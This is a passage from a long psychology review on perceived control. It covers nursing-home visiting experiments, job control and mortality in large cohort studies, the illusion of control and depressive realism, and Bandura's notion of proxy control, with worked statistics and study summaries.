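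The decline among residents who were only told when their visits would happen is the hardest to explain by loss of control, because they never had any control over the visits. Violated expectations could explain it, since these residents had learned to expect a student at known times. If so, the harm came from losing something dependable, and losing control was only one way that could happen.

Having controlled their visits did not seem to protect residents when the visits stopped. The rat experiments might have suggested it would, since rats that had been able to stop shocks coped better with defeat by another rat a week later. The revised theory of helplessness can accommodate this result, because the protective circuit seems to immunise only during something aversive, and a visit from a pleasant student is not aversive.

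### Simpler explanations

Chance may explain the decline without any change in the residents' expectations. The groups were small, so some of the difference between them after two months was probably luck. A few residents in the more successful groups may have been having a good month, or a few in the other groups a bad one. Groups that scored highest partly by luck would tend to fall back later, even if nobody had disappointed them.

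Any real benefit would probably have faded as well. *Systematic review of the effective components of psychosocial interventions*, a 2017 review of programmes run by care home staff for people with dementia, found no evidence that any of them still worked after six months. In one of the better studies, residents had fewer depressive symptoms and less verbal aggression up to six months later, but that programme included monthly follow-up sessions. Schulz's residents did not have dementia as a group, and their visitors were students rather than trained carers. Still, it would have been unusual for two months of visits to make any difference two years later.

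If the benefit wore off, the residents who had gained should have fallen back to the level of the others and then aged at the same rate. Schulz and Hanusa found a pattern much like this, with a steep drop in the groups that had risen and little change in the others. Only a fall below the others would show that the residents would have been better off without the visits. The results lean in that direction, but small groups of people in their eighties are likely to differ somewhat in health anyway.

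Old people in institutions also tend to lose abilities over two years. *Clowning in care*, a 2026 study of clowns who visited care homes, reports that residents had more difficulty looking after themselves after two years whether or not the clowns visited them. Depressive mood fell more among the visited residents in the first year, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant by the end of the second. Ordinary ageing can therefore account for some decline in health, though it would not explain why only half of Schulz's residents declined.

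The residents who declined might also have missed the students' company, regardless of who had arranged the visits. The group with surprise visits is some evidence against this, because they lost their visitors too and stayed fairly stable. But a student who arrives at an agreed time may become a friend more easily than one who turns up unannounced, so the residents who declined may have lost company they valued more.

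Later trials of visiting do not settle whether people are harmed when visits end. *Friendly visiting by a volunteer for reducing loneliness or social isolation*, a 2023 review, reports depression scores from two trials after the visits had ended. In one, people who had received visits scored 0.6 points lower than those who had not. In the other, measured after a year, they scored 5.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 4.4 points lower to 16.2 points higher, which is compatible with considerable harm or none. Neither difference was significant, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

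The experiment could not separate the effects of losing control and losing company because the residents lost both on the same day. A experiment that could separate them would have the students visit just as often and for just as long, but at times somebody else chose. Residents would then lose only their say in the visits, so a decline would suggest that losing control was harmful in itself. Stroebel's monkeys, which lost a lever they no longer needed, are closer to this case.

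### Lending people control

Schulz and Hanusa also asked whether researchers should run experiments like this on people at all. Theirs was meant to help, and for two months it apparently did. If it then left residents worse off than before, the harm came from ending something good, as nearly every field experiment does when the money or the academic year runs out.

Residents of an institution are badly placed to protect themselves from this. They cannot easily replace a visitor who leaves, and they may agree to take part because they have so little else to do. Their consent to the visits also doesn't cover the ending. A resident might gladly accept two months of company but decline if she knew she might feel worse for a long time afterwards.

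On the other hand, a rule against giving people anything that must later end would forbid most of what makes life in a home bearable, including visits from grandchildren who live abroad. Two good months are worth something even if they do not last. The evidence of lasting harm is weak, so refusing the visits would give up a fairly likely benefit to avoid an uncertain harm.

Researchers have options between these extremes. They could tell residents from the start when the visits will end, which would at least make the loss predictable. They could reduce the visits gradually, or find volunteers to take over from the students. Instead of visits, they could give residents something the home can keep up without the researchers, such as a choice of mealtimes. None of these is expensive, but each has to be arranged before the experiment begins.

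They would also have to check on people again later. In 18 of the 32 studies that Dickens and colleagues reviewed, researchers assessed participants only once after the start, so they could not have detected a gain that later reversed. Schulz's original experiment is one of the 18, and the review counts it as effective based on its results at two months.

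## Control beliefs, health and survival in large populations

The experiments in care homes involved too few people to show whether control affects how long people live. Large surveys follow thousands or millions of people for years and can detect much smaller differences. But survey researchers don't assign people more or less control, and those who have little of it also tend to have less money, less education and worse health. The main dispute is how much of their extra illness comes from these other disadvantages.

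### Civil servants in London

The best-known of these surveys is Whitehall II, which began in 1985 with 10,308 office staff aged 35 to 55 in 20 government departments. The researchers measured job control with 15 questions. Some were about authority, such as whether people had a say in decisions and could choose when to take a break. Others were about whether the work was varied or boring and whether it taught them anything new. The score therefore covers more than control in the sense of ΔP, because someone with an interesting job can score fairly well even if they decide little.

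In *Low job control and risk of coronary heart disease in Whitehall II* (1997), Bosma, Marmot and colleagues found that staff with low control on two occasions three years apart had 1.93 times the odds of developing heart disease over about five years, compared with staff who had high control on both occasions (confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77). Job demands and support from colleagues made no difference.

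Personnel managers also rated the jobs, and low control by their ratings predicted heart disease too. Davey Smith, Macleod and colleagues point out in *Psycho-social stress, lifestyle and socio-economic inequalities in morbidity and mortality* that people who complain easily may report both little control and a lot of chest pain. But an employee's gloominess should affect a manager's rating much less. The managers' ratings also come closer to measuring actual control, so the link with heart disease does not seem to depend entirely on how employees felt about their jobs.

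The staff had reported most of the illnesses in the early results themselves. After about 11 years, the researchers had checked diagnoses against medical records. Men in the lowest third for control had developed heart disease at a rate about 55 per cent higher than men in the highest third. The link was less clear in women. High demands now predicted heart disease as well.

### Low control or low rank

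Whitehall clerks had more heart disease than senior administrators. *Contribution of job control and other risk factors to social variations* (1997) attributes more of this difference to low job control than to any other factor it examined. Men in the lowest grade had 1.5 times the odds of heart disease of men in the highest. Adjusting for job control reduced the ratio to about 1.2, and also adjusting for height, smoking and other standard risks reduced it to 0.95.

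Control and rank are hard to separate because they are correlated, at a little over 0.5 in Whitehall. Adjusting for control therefore also removes some of the effect of low pay, poor housing and a deprived childhood. The researchers also adjusted for rank, and among men the link between control and heart disease remained. But a person's grade at 45 is a crude measure of their circumstances since birth, so adjusting for it may leave much of the effect of poverty in place.

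Macleod and Davey Smith (2003), in *Psychosocial factors and public health*, argue that misery and disease may occur together without one causing the other, because both are more common among people in poor material conditions. They add that attempts to improve people's psychological circumstances had so far done little for their objectively measured physical health.

Data on 5,388 men from 27 Scottish workplaces show how misleading such a link can be. The better-off men reported more stress. On a scale from 1 to 8, professionals averaged 4.4 and unskilled workers 2.8. The men under more stress smoked more, yet over 21 years the most stressed men died of smoking-related cancers at about two thirds of the rate of the least stressed. The likelier explanation is that the stressed men had led more comfortable lives, not that stress protected them, but adjusting for social position, smoking and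 other risks removed only a little of the apparent benefit.

This shows that adjustment can fail, but not that it failed in Whitehall. Stress is also different from lack of control. A senior manager may feel stressed because so much depends on his decisions.

### Four and a half million Swedes

If low control is partly a marker of a hard life, its link with death should weaken as researchers take more of people's backgrounds into account. *Trajectories of psychosocial working conditions and all-cause and cause-specific mortality* (Pan, Almroth and colleagues, 2023) followed about 4.5 million people in Sweden, of whom 116,242 died between 2010 and 2019. The researchers gave each person the average level of control reported in national surveys by workers of the same sex in the same occupation, rather than asking people about their own jobs. The table shows how much higher the death rate was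 in the occupations with the least control than in those with the most.

| Deaths | Adjusted for age | Also for family background, past illness and similar factors | Also for education |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, men | 87% | 52% | 32% |
| All causes, women | 57% | 44% | 16% |
| Heart and circulation, men | 121% | 69% | 45% |
| Heart and circulation, women | 133% | 101% | 42% |
| Suicide, men | 116% | 76% | 49% |
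| Suicide, women | 76% | 47% | 32% |

The adjustments removed nearly two thirds of the excess in deaths from all causes among men and nearly three quarters among women. The remaining excess could be due to low control, or to disadvantages that the registers do not record, such as smoking and diet. Adjusting for education could also remove part of the effect of control. Two people in the same occupation get the same control score, but the better educated one may have more control, and the adjustment would then attribute some of its benefit to education.

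Even after every adjustment, people in demanding occupations died less often than people in undemanding ones, by 20 per cent for men and 27 per cent for women. Hard work may be good for people, but Pan and colleagues suspect that the occupational averages also reflect other features of the jobs. If the adjustments left in a false benefit from high demands, they may also have left in a false harm from low control.

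Men in undemanding jobs with little control had a death rate 19 per cent higher than men in undemanding jobs with more control, and for women the difference was 13 per cent. Overwork cannot explain these differences, because both groups had undemanding jobs. Pan and colleagues suggest that undemanding jobs with little control bore people and leave their abilities unused.

Other studies disagree on whether control is the part of a job that matters for cardiovascular health. *Psychosocial work exposures of the job strain model and cardiovascular mortality*, a French study, found a link between low control and deaths from cardiovascular disease, and cites a meta-analysis in which low control was the only working condition significantly linked to deaths from coronary heart disease. But *Job Strain, Job Insecurity, and Incident Cardiovascular Disease*, which followed 22,086 American women for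 ten years, found that women in demanding jobs, whether their control was high or low, had 38 per cent more cardiovascular disease than women with high control in undemanding jobs.

*Psychosocial work exposures and health outcomes*, which combines 72 reviews, found that working conditions in general had slightly stronger links with mental disorders, particularly depression, than with heart disease and stroke. *Job strain and effort–reward imbalance as risk factors for type 2 diabetes* reports no clear link between job control and diabetes in Whitehall II, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

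### When illness comes first

Illness can also reduce people's sense of control, which researchers call reverse causation. Suppose a man's arteries are narrowing but he doesn't know it. He tires easily, falls behind and begins to feel he has little control over his work. A survey records this feeling, and four years later he has a heart attack. The feeling appears in the data before the heart disease does, even though the disease began first and lowered his sense of control.

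One way to check for reverse causation is to exclude people who fall ill soon after the survey, since they are the most likely to have been ill already. *Chronic Occupational Stress and Immune–Inflammatory Dysregulation*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis of 197,473 people in 13 European studies. People with job strain, which means high demands combined with low control, developed heart disease at a rate 23 per cent higher than the others. The link remained when the researchers excluded cases from the first three years or the first five. This makes reverse causation less likely, although heart disease can develop over much longer periods.

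A second remedy is to measure people repeatedly and see what happens when their job strain changes. If strain causes heart disease, people who move into strained jobs should become more likely to develop it, and those who move out should eventually become less likely to. Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, which covered 1.66 million employees in Denmark and again judged strain by the typical conditions of each occupation. Overall, employees in strained jobs had a 10 per cent higher rate of heart disease. If strain caused the difference, it added between one and two cases a year for every 10,000 people.

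They then looked at changes from one year to the next, and at heart disease in the year after that:

| Change | Rate of heart disease compared with people who stayed in jobs without strain |
|---|---|
| Stayed in a job with strain | 7% higher |
| Moved into strain | 20% higher |
| Moved out of strain | 20% higher |
| Entered work, job with strain | 23% higher |
| Entered work, job without strain | 4% higher (not significant) |

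Rugulies and colleagues regard the increase after people moved into strain as perhaps their best evidence that strain is harmful. They attribute the equal increase after people moved out to reverse causation, since employees with early symptoms may look for easier work. Both explanations are possible, but the need for a different one for each group is suspicious. Most of the people who moved in either direction had changed occupation, and people often do so after an illness, a dismissal or a divorce. Such events could have raised the risk in both groups regardless of strain.

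Longer exposure was not associated with greater risk, either. Compared with people who had spent none of the previous five years in strained jobs, the rate of heart disease was 21 per cent higher among those who had spent one or two years in them and 14 per cent higher among those who had spent all five. Perhaps people who could not bear such jobs had left them. Among people entering work, only those who took strained jobs had a significantly higher risk. This fits a harmful effect better, but those people may also have had fewer qualifications.

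### Control over life as a whole

Some surveys ask about people's sense of control over life in general rather than over their work, much as locus-of-control questionnaires do. Lachman and Weaver (1998) analysed three national samples totalling nearly 5,700 American adults. People with lower incomes felt less able to achieve their goals and more constrained by obstacles, and their health was worse. At every level of income, those with a stronger sense of control were healthier, more satisfied with their lives and less depressed. The poorest people with a strong sense of control were about as well as people with higher incomes.

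These surveys recorded beliefs and health at the same time, so they cannot show which affected the other. In *Perceived Control Reduces Mortality Risk at Low, Not High, Education Levels*, Turiano, Chapman, Lachman and colleagues (2014) instead measured the sense of control in 6,135 Americans aged 25 to 75, then followed them for 14 years, during which 570 died. The measure used twelve statements, including "I can do just about anything I really set my mind to" and "What happens in my life is often beyond my control".

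A sense of control one standard deviation higher went with a 13 per cent lower death rate, after adjustment for age, sex, race and education. But the benefit depended on education. For each standard deviation of extra education, the ratio of death rates moved towards 1 by a factor of about 1.12. Taking the 13 per cent as the figure for someone of average education, the ratios for people one standard deviation below and above the average are roughly

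$$\frac{0.87}{1.12} \approx 0.78 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.87 \times 1.12 \approx 0.97$$

A stronger sense of control was associated with a death rate about 22 per cent lower among less educated people, but hardly any lower among more educated people. Turiano and colleagues found no link among people with a college degree.

They had considered two predictions. The results fit the prediction that the advantages of education protect people whatever they believe, so that beliefs matter only for those without these advantages. The other was that poverty might leave people so little choice that their beliefs make no difference, because being determined to eat well doesn't help someone who can't afford healthy food.

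These findings also fit a less encouraging explanation. Turiano and colleagues adjusted for education but not for income, and a person who left school early and feels in control may be one who found a good job and bought a house. That person has more money and more actual control than others with the same schooling. Reverse causation is possible too, since someone seriously ill has good reason to agree that life is often beyond their control. Adjusting for existing health and smoking reduced the difference between education levels by about a third. But the survey measured these at the same time as the beliefs, so it cannot show whether poor health had weakened people's sense of control or resulted from a weak one.

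John (2023), in *Effect of social class on personal control beliefs*, found a connection between status and a sense of control across 60 countries, not only rich ones. People whose parents had a higher social class also felt more in control. In experiments, making people feel that they belonged to a higher or lower class raised or lowered their sense of control. People's beliefs about control therefore depend partly on their position in society, which makes it harder to treat those beliefs as an independent cause of good health.

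The effects of a low sense of control may vary more between cultures than its causes do. In the online studies by Msetfi and colleagues, the relation between a low sense of control and depression depended on how far people put the group before the individual. The large studies of illness and death come mainly from Europe and the United States, so their figures may not hold where people value personal control less.

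### Believing in control where there is little

A strong sense of control can also go with worse health. A review reproduced in a Lumen Learning health psychology course cites a finding that people with stronger beliefs in their own mastery had more atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the arteries that can lead to heart attacks. Other known risk factors did not explain this. The review suggests that such people may expect more control than they can have, and that their bodies stay aroused as they keep trying to get it.

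This is only one finding, and the explanation is a reasonable guess, since it depends on how much control these people really had, which is unknown. A belief in control can improve health by leading people to act, for example by giving up smoking or seeing a doctor about a lump. Where nothing works, the same belief leads to wasted effort, as when Hiroto's students with an internal locus of control kept pressing a button that had no effect.

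If so, the benefit of the belief should depend on ΔP. The less educated Americans had fewer options than graduates, but they could still change their diet, job or doctor, so their belief in control was partly true. Their longer survival is evidence that such a belief helps people with limited control. We can infer very little from it about people with no control, because national surveys include almost nobody in that position.

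## Judging control over a light: the illusion of control and depressive realism

Surveys that link a sense of control to a longer life cannot show whether the people who feel in control are right. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set ΔP to zero, ask people how much control they had and compare their answers with the truth. Psychologists who did this in the 1970s concluded that most people overestimate their control, and that depressed people are better at noticing when they have none. Others then argued that overestimating control helps keep people mentally healthy.

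### Lottery tickets with football players on them

Ellen Langer, who published the Hamden nursing home experiment a year later, named the illusion of control in *The Illusion of Control* (1975). She defined it as expecting to succeed more often than the real odds justify. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe her best-known experiment. Office workers paid a dollar for a lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven picked their own card, and the experimenter gave 26 others a card matching one that someone in the first group had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had picked their card wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

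Every card was equally likely to win, so picking one gave people no control. Langer thought people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features typical of games of skill. She identified four of these skill cues: choice, familiarity, active involvement and competition. Craps players, for example, throw the dice hard when they want high numbers.

Another of her six experiments varied how involved people were with a lottery ticket. Some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days, while others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, everyone could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Sixty-four per cent of those who had learned their numbers gradually kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The gradual learners were also more confident of winning.

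The confidence ratings matter because a high asking price is poor evidence of an illusion. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that people may ask a high price because they like the player they picked, or dread selling a ticket that then wins, even if they don't think their ticket has a better chance.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of choice. Kühberger and colleagues (1995), quoted in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), tried to replicate it in four experiments and failed each time. Klusowski and colleagues later ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people, and preregistered them by recording their plans before collecting the data. In the first, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale, the choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49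 and the others at 5.45. In another experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and choosers and non-choosers both bet 21 cents on average. Choosing also made no difference when the odds were hard to work out or when the researchers did not reveal them. Choosers felt more likely to succeed when choosing actually improved their odds.

One of these experiments comes close to testing whether an empty choice feels like control when nobody has revealed that it is empty, a question Langlois and colleagues left open. Klusowski and colleagues showed 301 people four identical-looking chocolates and said that the flavours might differ, although all four were plain dark chocolate. People who picked their own expected to enjoy it, and did enjoy it, about as much as people who received one at random. The researchers asked about satisfaction, not control, so the choosers may still have felt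 more in control.

In later experiments with a prize hidden in one of several boxes, a minority of choosers did rate their own box as the most likely to win. But when the researchers asked people both before and after the choice, the choosers who favoured their box had already favoured it before choosing. If some people wrongly think the middle box of three is lucky, all of them will take it when they can choose, but only a third will get it when a computer assigns the boxes at random. The choosers will then have more faith in their boxes, on average, than the people who were assigned one, even though choosing has not changed anyone's mind.

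Clark and Wohl reply that this is not so far from Langer's view. People who play their children's birthdays in a lottery also believe those numbers are special before choosing them. This is a fair defence of the claim that illusions exist, but it means giving up the claim that anyone can produce one by offering people a choice.

### A button and a green light

In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, who had just helped to reformulate the theory of learned helplessness, measured the illusion more directly by asking people how much control they had. *Les jugements de contingence chez les individus dépressifs et non dépressifs* (Bujold, Henry and colleagues, 2018) describes how Alloy and Abramson divided students into depressed and nondepressed groups by their scores on the Beck Depression Inventory. The cut-off was about ten points out of a possible 63, so most of the depressed group had mild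 symptoms.

A typical problem had 40 rounds. In each round, the student had three seconds to press a button or leave it alone, and then a green light came on or stayed off. At the end, the student estimated their control over the light on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Alloy and Abramson set the true value beforehand:

| Experiment | ΔP | Did the light affect the student's money? |
|---|---|---|
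| 1 | 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 | No |
| 2 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.50 | Yes |

When money was involved, some students gained a little each time the light came on and others lost a little.

Nondepressed students overestimated their control over the light when they had none and it came on often or earned them money. When they had control but the light cost them money, they underestimated it. The depressed students' estimates were more accurate. Most comparisons involved only eight depressed and eight nondepressed students of the same sex.

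Helplessness theory had predicted that depressed people would see less connection between their actions and events than other people do, because they mistakenly carried over a sense of helplessness from earlier experience. When the light was uncontrollable, the depressed students did see less connection, but their judgments were accurate, while the healthy students overestimated their control. Psychologists called this finding depressive realism.

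### How a useless button can seem to work

Take a problem in which the light comes on in three quarters of the rounds, whatever the student does. One student presses in 32 of the 40 rounds and another in only eight:

| | Presses often | Presses rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed, light came on | 24 | 6 |
| Pressed, light stayed off | 8 | 2 |
| Did not press, light came on | 6 | 24 |
| Did not press, light stayed off | 2 | 8 |

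Neither student has any control:

$$\Delta P_{\text{often}} = \frac{24}{32} - \frac{6}{8} = 0.75 - 0.75 = 0$$

$$\Delta P_{\text{rarely}} = \frac{6}{8} - \frac{24}{32} = 0.75 - 0.75 = 0$$

But the first student sees the light follow a press 24 times and has only eight other rounds for comparison, while the second sees it come on 24 times when they haven't pressed. If the light came on in a quarter of the rounds instead, the first student's 32 presses would bring only eight lights, and the button would correctly look useless. Msetfi and colleagues report that people judge their control to be higher when the outcome is frequent, even though ΔP is zero either way.

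This may explain depressive realism. Depressed people tend to be more passive, so they may press less often and see more of what happens when they don't press. *Illusions of causality* proposes this explanation, and *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* examines it. If it is right, the depressed students had better evidence than the others, not better reasoning, and a non-depressed student who pressed half as often might have reached the same answer.

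Even a perfect record of the rounds can mislead. If a computer decides by chance whether to light the bulb in each round, the two percentages will seldom match exactly. For the student who presses often, the typical gap between them is

$$\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 \times \left(\frac{1}{32} + \frac{1}{8}\right)} \approx 0.17$$

or 17 percentage points in one direction or the other. A scale that starts at zero also leaves no room to underestimate a control of zero, so every error looks like an illusion.

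### Underestimating control

When people have a lot of control, they make the opposite error and underestimate it. Klusowski and colleagues cite Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) among the researchers who have offered other explanations for apparent illusions of control. One such explanation is that people who are unsure how much control they have guess somewhere in the middle. They would then guess too high when they have little control and too low when they have a lot, even with no wish to flatter themselves.

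Depressed people may give lower estimates of their control however much they have. This bias would make their estimates more accurate when they have no control (ΔP is zero), so to distinguish it from realism, experimenters have to test people who do have some. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) reports such a test with psychiatric patients who had major depression. The patients underestimated their control when they had some. When they had none, they were less likely than healthy people to overestimate it, but largely because they thought the good outcome had come less often.

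Bujold and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined 16 studies with 1,167 participants. Depressed people were 0.22 standard deviations more accurate than others when ΔP was zero. They were 0.30 standard deviations less accurate when ΔP was 0.75 or 1, although this second figure comes from few comparisons and fell just short of statistical significance. Their greater accuracy at zero therefore seems more like a result of general pessimism than of better judgment about control.

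### The claim that illusions are healthy

In 1988, Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown made the illusion of control part of a larger theory. They argued that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control and expect too much of the future. In their view, these positive illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively. Bujold and colleagues suggest that having no control over the green light threatens people's self-esteem, and that overestimating their control defends it. Depressed people may be less motivated to defend their self-esteem, so they judge their control accurately.

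The theory contradicted a long tradition that treated accurate perception as part of mental health. It also posed a problem for cognitive therapy, because if depressed people's gloomy interpretations are already accurate, learning to question them should not make anyone feel better.

Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied in 1994 that neither the reasoning nor the evidence established that positive illusions promote mental health. One difficulty is showing that a belief is an illusion. A woman who says she drives better than most people may be right, and researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire. The green light experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter knows the true ΔP, but researchers have no known true value to compare with most of what people believe about their lives.

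Roy Baumeister proposed in 1989 that there is an optimal margin of illusion, a compromise that Bujold and colleagues favour. People who see themselves too accurately may never attempt anything difficult, while those with very inflated views make bad decisions and are open to painful correction. This is plausible but hard to test without saying how large the best illusion is. Bortolotti and Antrobus, in *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism*, reviewed later research on whether inaccurate beliefs about oneself are good for people, and found that recent studies gave reason for caution.

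### Depressive realism in larger samples

Moore and Fresco published the first meta-analysis of depressive realism in 2012, covering 75 studies and 7,305 people. On average, depressed people were too positive by 0.14 standard deviations and nondepressed people by 0.29. Depressed people's overall advantage in accuracy was tiny, at 0.07. It was 0.15 in studies with no objective standard of truth but only 0.03 in studies that had one, which is weak support for the idea that depressed people are realistic.

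The later analysis by Bujold and colleagues covered only contingency tasks like the green light and put the advantage at 0.14. At that size, a randomly chosen depressed person would be more accurate than a randomly chosen nondepressed person about 54 per cent of the time. The measure is also relative, so depressed people may still overestimate their control, but by slightly less.

Msetfi and three colleagues offered a different explanation of the original result in 2005. Between rounds there is a pause in which the student does nothing and no light appears. People may unconsciously treat these pauses as extra rounds without a press. Suppose that a student presses in 20 of 40 three-second rounds, and that the light comes on 15 times with a press and 15 times without. A pause of 15 seconds is as long as five rounds, so counting all the pauses would add 200 empty rounds:

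$$\Delta P = \frac{15}{20} - \frac{15}{20 + 200} \approx 0.75 - 0.07 = 0.68$$

With three-second pauses, the same calculation adds 40 empty rounds and gives 0.50. People's estimates would rise even if they counted only some of the pauses. Bujold and colleagues list the 2005 experiments as comparing 32 depressed with 32 nondepressed people, and then 24 with 24. The groups differed when the pauses were long but not when they were short. On this account, nondepressed people take more notice of what surrounds the task, and their "illusion" has little to do with self-esteem.

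The pauses in Alloy and Abramson's experiments averaged 14 seconds, which fits this explanation. But across studies, Bujold and colleagues found no tendency for longer pauses to produce more depressive realism, though few studies had varied the pause length.

*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students, challenged depressive realism most directly. (This is Don Moore, who also worked on the 2011 paper about misjudged control.) SciTechDaily describes the task as 40 rounds with a button and a light bulb. Two groups had no control, and the light came on in a quarter of the rounds for one group and three quarters for the other. A third group had some control. Among the students, depression made little difference to estimates of control. Among the online workers, those who were more depressed overestimated their control, which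 is the reverse of depressive realism. The researchers suspected that anxiety might explain this. Depression was unrelated to how far people overrated their scores on an intelligence test.

Bujold and colleagues estimate that the advantage in Alloy and Abramson's experiments was about 0.4 standard deviations. The online sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an advantage of that size, but it could easily have missed one of 0.14, which would take about 800 people in each group to detect four times out of five. So Dev and colleagues give good reason to reject the effect as Alloy and Abramson reported it, but a much smaller one could still exist.

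It is also debatable whether they repeated the original experiment closely enough. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* mentions this doubt in connection with the psychologist Brian Nosek. Presumably nobody watched the online workers, whereas Alloy and Abramson's students had an experimenter in the room. Bujold and colleagues found a depressive advantage of 0.22 when someone else was present and none in private, although the difference was not quite significant. But *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which depressed students seemed to be the overconfident ones when somebody watched.

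Smaller tests are just as inconsistent. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people with few depressive symptoms rated their control over an uncontrollable outcome at about 15, while people with more symptoms rated it at about 1. The difference was barely statistically significant. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* reports that depressed and healthy people misjudged their control similarly, even when the depressed people had been encouraged to dwell on their feelings. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more depressed than the comparison group but just as prone to the illusion of control when rewards were frequent.

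*Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), the largest review so far, combined 130 articles with 33,043 participants and included many tasks besides judgments of control. Overall, depressed people were slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations. Depressive realism was more likely in tasks about control, and distortion was more likely in severe depression. Distortion was also more common in papers that did not mention depressive realism, perhaps because researchers who have the theory in mind choose tasks that favour it or are readier to publish when it succeeds. The headline of a university announcement carried by Asia Research News was nevertheless that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment.

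Researchers can also test people's judgment objectively by comparing their predictions about real life with what happens. In a study described in PsyPost's *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, very depressed people expected fewer good events than they experienced, while people with little depression expected too many.

### What illusions cost

Someone who keeps pressing a disconnected "door close" button in a lift loses nothing. An illusion of control does harm when people pay to use the control they imagine they have, or give up something better for it. Langer's participants gave up better odds when they refused to swap their lottery tickets.

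Gambling companies sell games that give players an illusion of control. Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a button that stops the reels. The machine determines the result by the time the reels start to turn, so the button affects only when the player sees it. Yet many gamblers feel that they caused the win when they stop the reels and the symbols line up. Other machines let players choose how many lines to bet on. Betting on more lines brings small wins more often but does not change the overall rate of return.

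People with gambling problems hold stronger illusions of control than other gamblers. They may gamble more because of the illusions, or years of gambling may have taught them to see patterns in chance. In one experiment, people with gambling problems also overestimated how well an imaginary medicine worked, which suggests that their error extends beyond gambling. Correcting the error may not be enough to change how they gamble. An undergraduate statistics course that covered the mathematics of gambling improved students' test scores but did not change their gambling.

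According to Clark and Wohl, stock traders and people who bet on poker and sport also overestimate their skill. Skill does affect their results, so ΔP is above zero and they are wrong only about how much control they have. This mistake may be harder to correct, because a trader who overrates herself can point to decisions that made money.

### Cause or accompaniment

The green-light experiments cannot show that the illusion protects anyone, because they compare people who already differed in mood. Mood may instead affect the illusion. Alloy, Abramson and Viscusi tested this in 1981 by changing people's moods before the task. Nondepressed women they had made sad judged their control accurately, and depressed women they had cheered up overestimated it. Activity could also explain the link between mood and the illusion, if energetic people are both less depressed and more inclined to keep pressing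 buttons.

To show that the illusion causes wellbeing, researchers would have to induce it in randomly chosen people and track their mood. Experiments with sham control over shocks come closest, along with one cited by Clark and Wohl in which a useless dial reduced panic in patients breathing air with added carbon dioxide. These are good evidence that a false belief in control can calm people for a few minutes, but not that it keeps them happy or free of depression.

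Clark and Wohl also say that later research, some of it by Langer, showed that illusory control improves the wellbeing of people who have lost control through illness, grief or old age. The Hamden nursing home is a poor example of this, because the control its residents gained was small but real.

So studies have shown that the illusion brings short-term relief, but not that it causes lasting wellbeing. Even the evidence that it accompanies wellbeing is weak. If overestimating control protected strongly against depression, people who are not depressed should overestimate it much more than people who are, but in the larger samples the two groups barely differ. However, controlling a light bulb is trivial, and illusions about one's health or marriage might matter more.

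## Control exercised through someone more powerful

People have what the psychologist Albert Bandura called proxy control when they get what they want by influencing others who have more power or skill (*Self efficacy mechanism in human agency*, 1982). For example, someone who can't mend a light may still be able to call an electrician. This differs from wrongly thinking that a button controls the light, which gives a person no influence over it.

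### Why people hand over control

Bandura thought that laboratory experiments gave a misleading idea of how much people want control. In most of them, participants only have to press a button to have control, and they clearly prefer to have it. Outside the laboratory, it can take years to learn how to control something and constant effort to stay good at it, and whoever is in charge gets blamed for failures. Bandura suggested that this is why jobs like running a company have to offer money, privileges and status to attract people.

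He cites studies in which Miller and her associates led some people to believe they were better than others at coping with a threat, and other people to believe they were worse. Those who thought they were better dealt with the threat themselves. The others readily let someone else do it, which gave them protection without the work or the worry about failing. This fits the minimax hypothesis, which implies that people should give control to whoever can best limit how bad things get.

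Handing over control has two drawbacks. The first is a loss of skill. People who doubt their ability rely on a proxy, so they get less practice, which gives them more reason to doubt their ability. This may have happened briefly to the nursing home residents who had help with a jigsaw puzzle and then did worse on their own. Bandura also describes research by Langer in which people did worse at things they were good at when they had a subordinate role or a label that implied incompetence, or even when a very confident person was present. These people still had the skill but used it badly, so a confident expert might weaken a client's performance well before the client gets out of practice.

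The second disadvantage is that the client's safety depends on the proxy's competence and goodwill. A patient who trusts her surgeon to cure her may worry less than one who thinks that recovery depends on her own diet and attitude, and she has less reason to blame herself if the treatment fails. But if it fails, she loses the reason for her confidence and may have nothing of her own to replace it. What she does next should depend on why she thinks it failed. She can look for a better surgeon if she thinks one could have cured her, but if she thinks nobody could have, she is like the father in Abramson and colleagues' example, whose helplessness is universal.

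### Choosing, instructing and dismissing a proxy

Proxy control is actual control if the proxy acts differently depending on what the client asks for. Suppose that a care home resident gets tea nine times out of ten when she asks a nurse for it, and one time out of ten when she doesn't:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{tea} \mid \text{asks}) - P(\text{tea} \mid \text{does not ask}) = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

In another home, the nurse brings tea at four o'clock every day whatever anyone says:

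$$\Delta P = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The second resident gets more tea, but only the first has proxy control.

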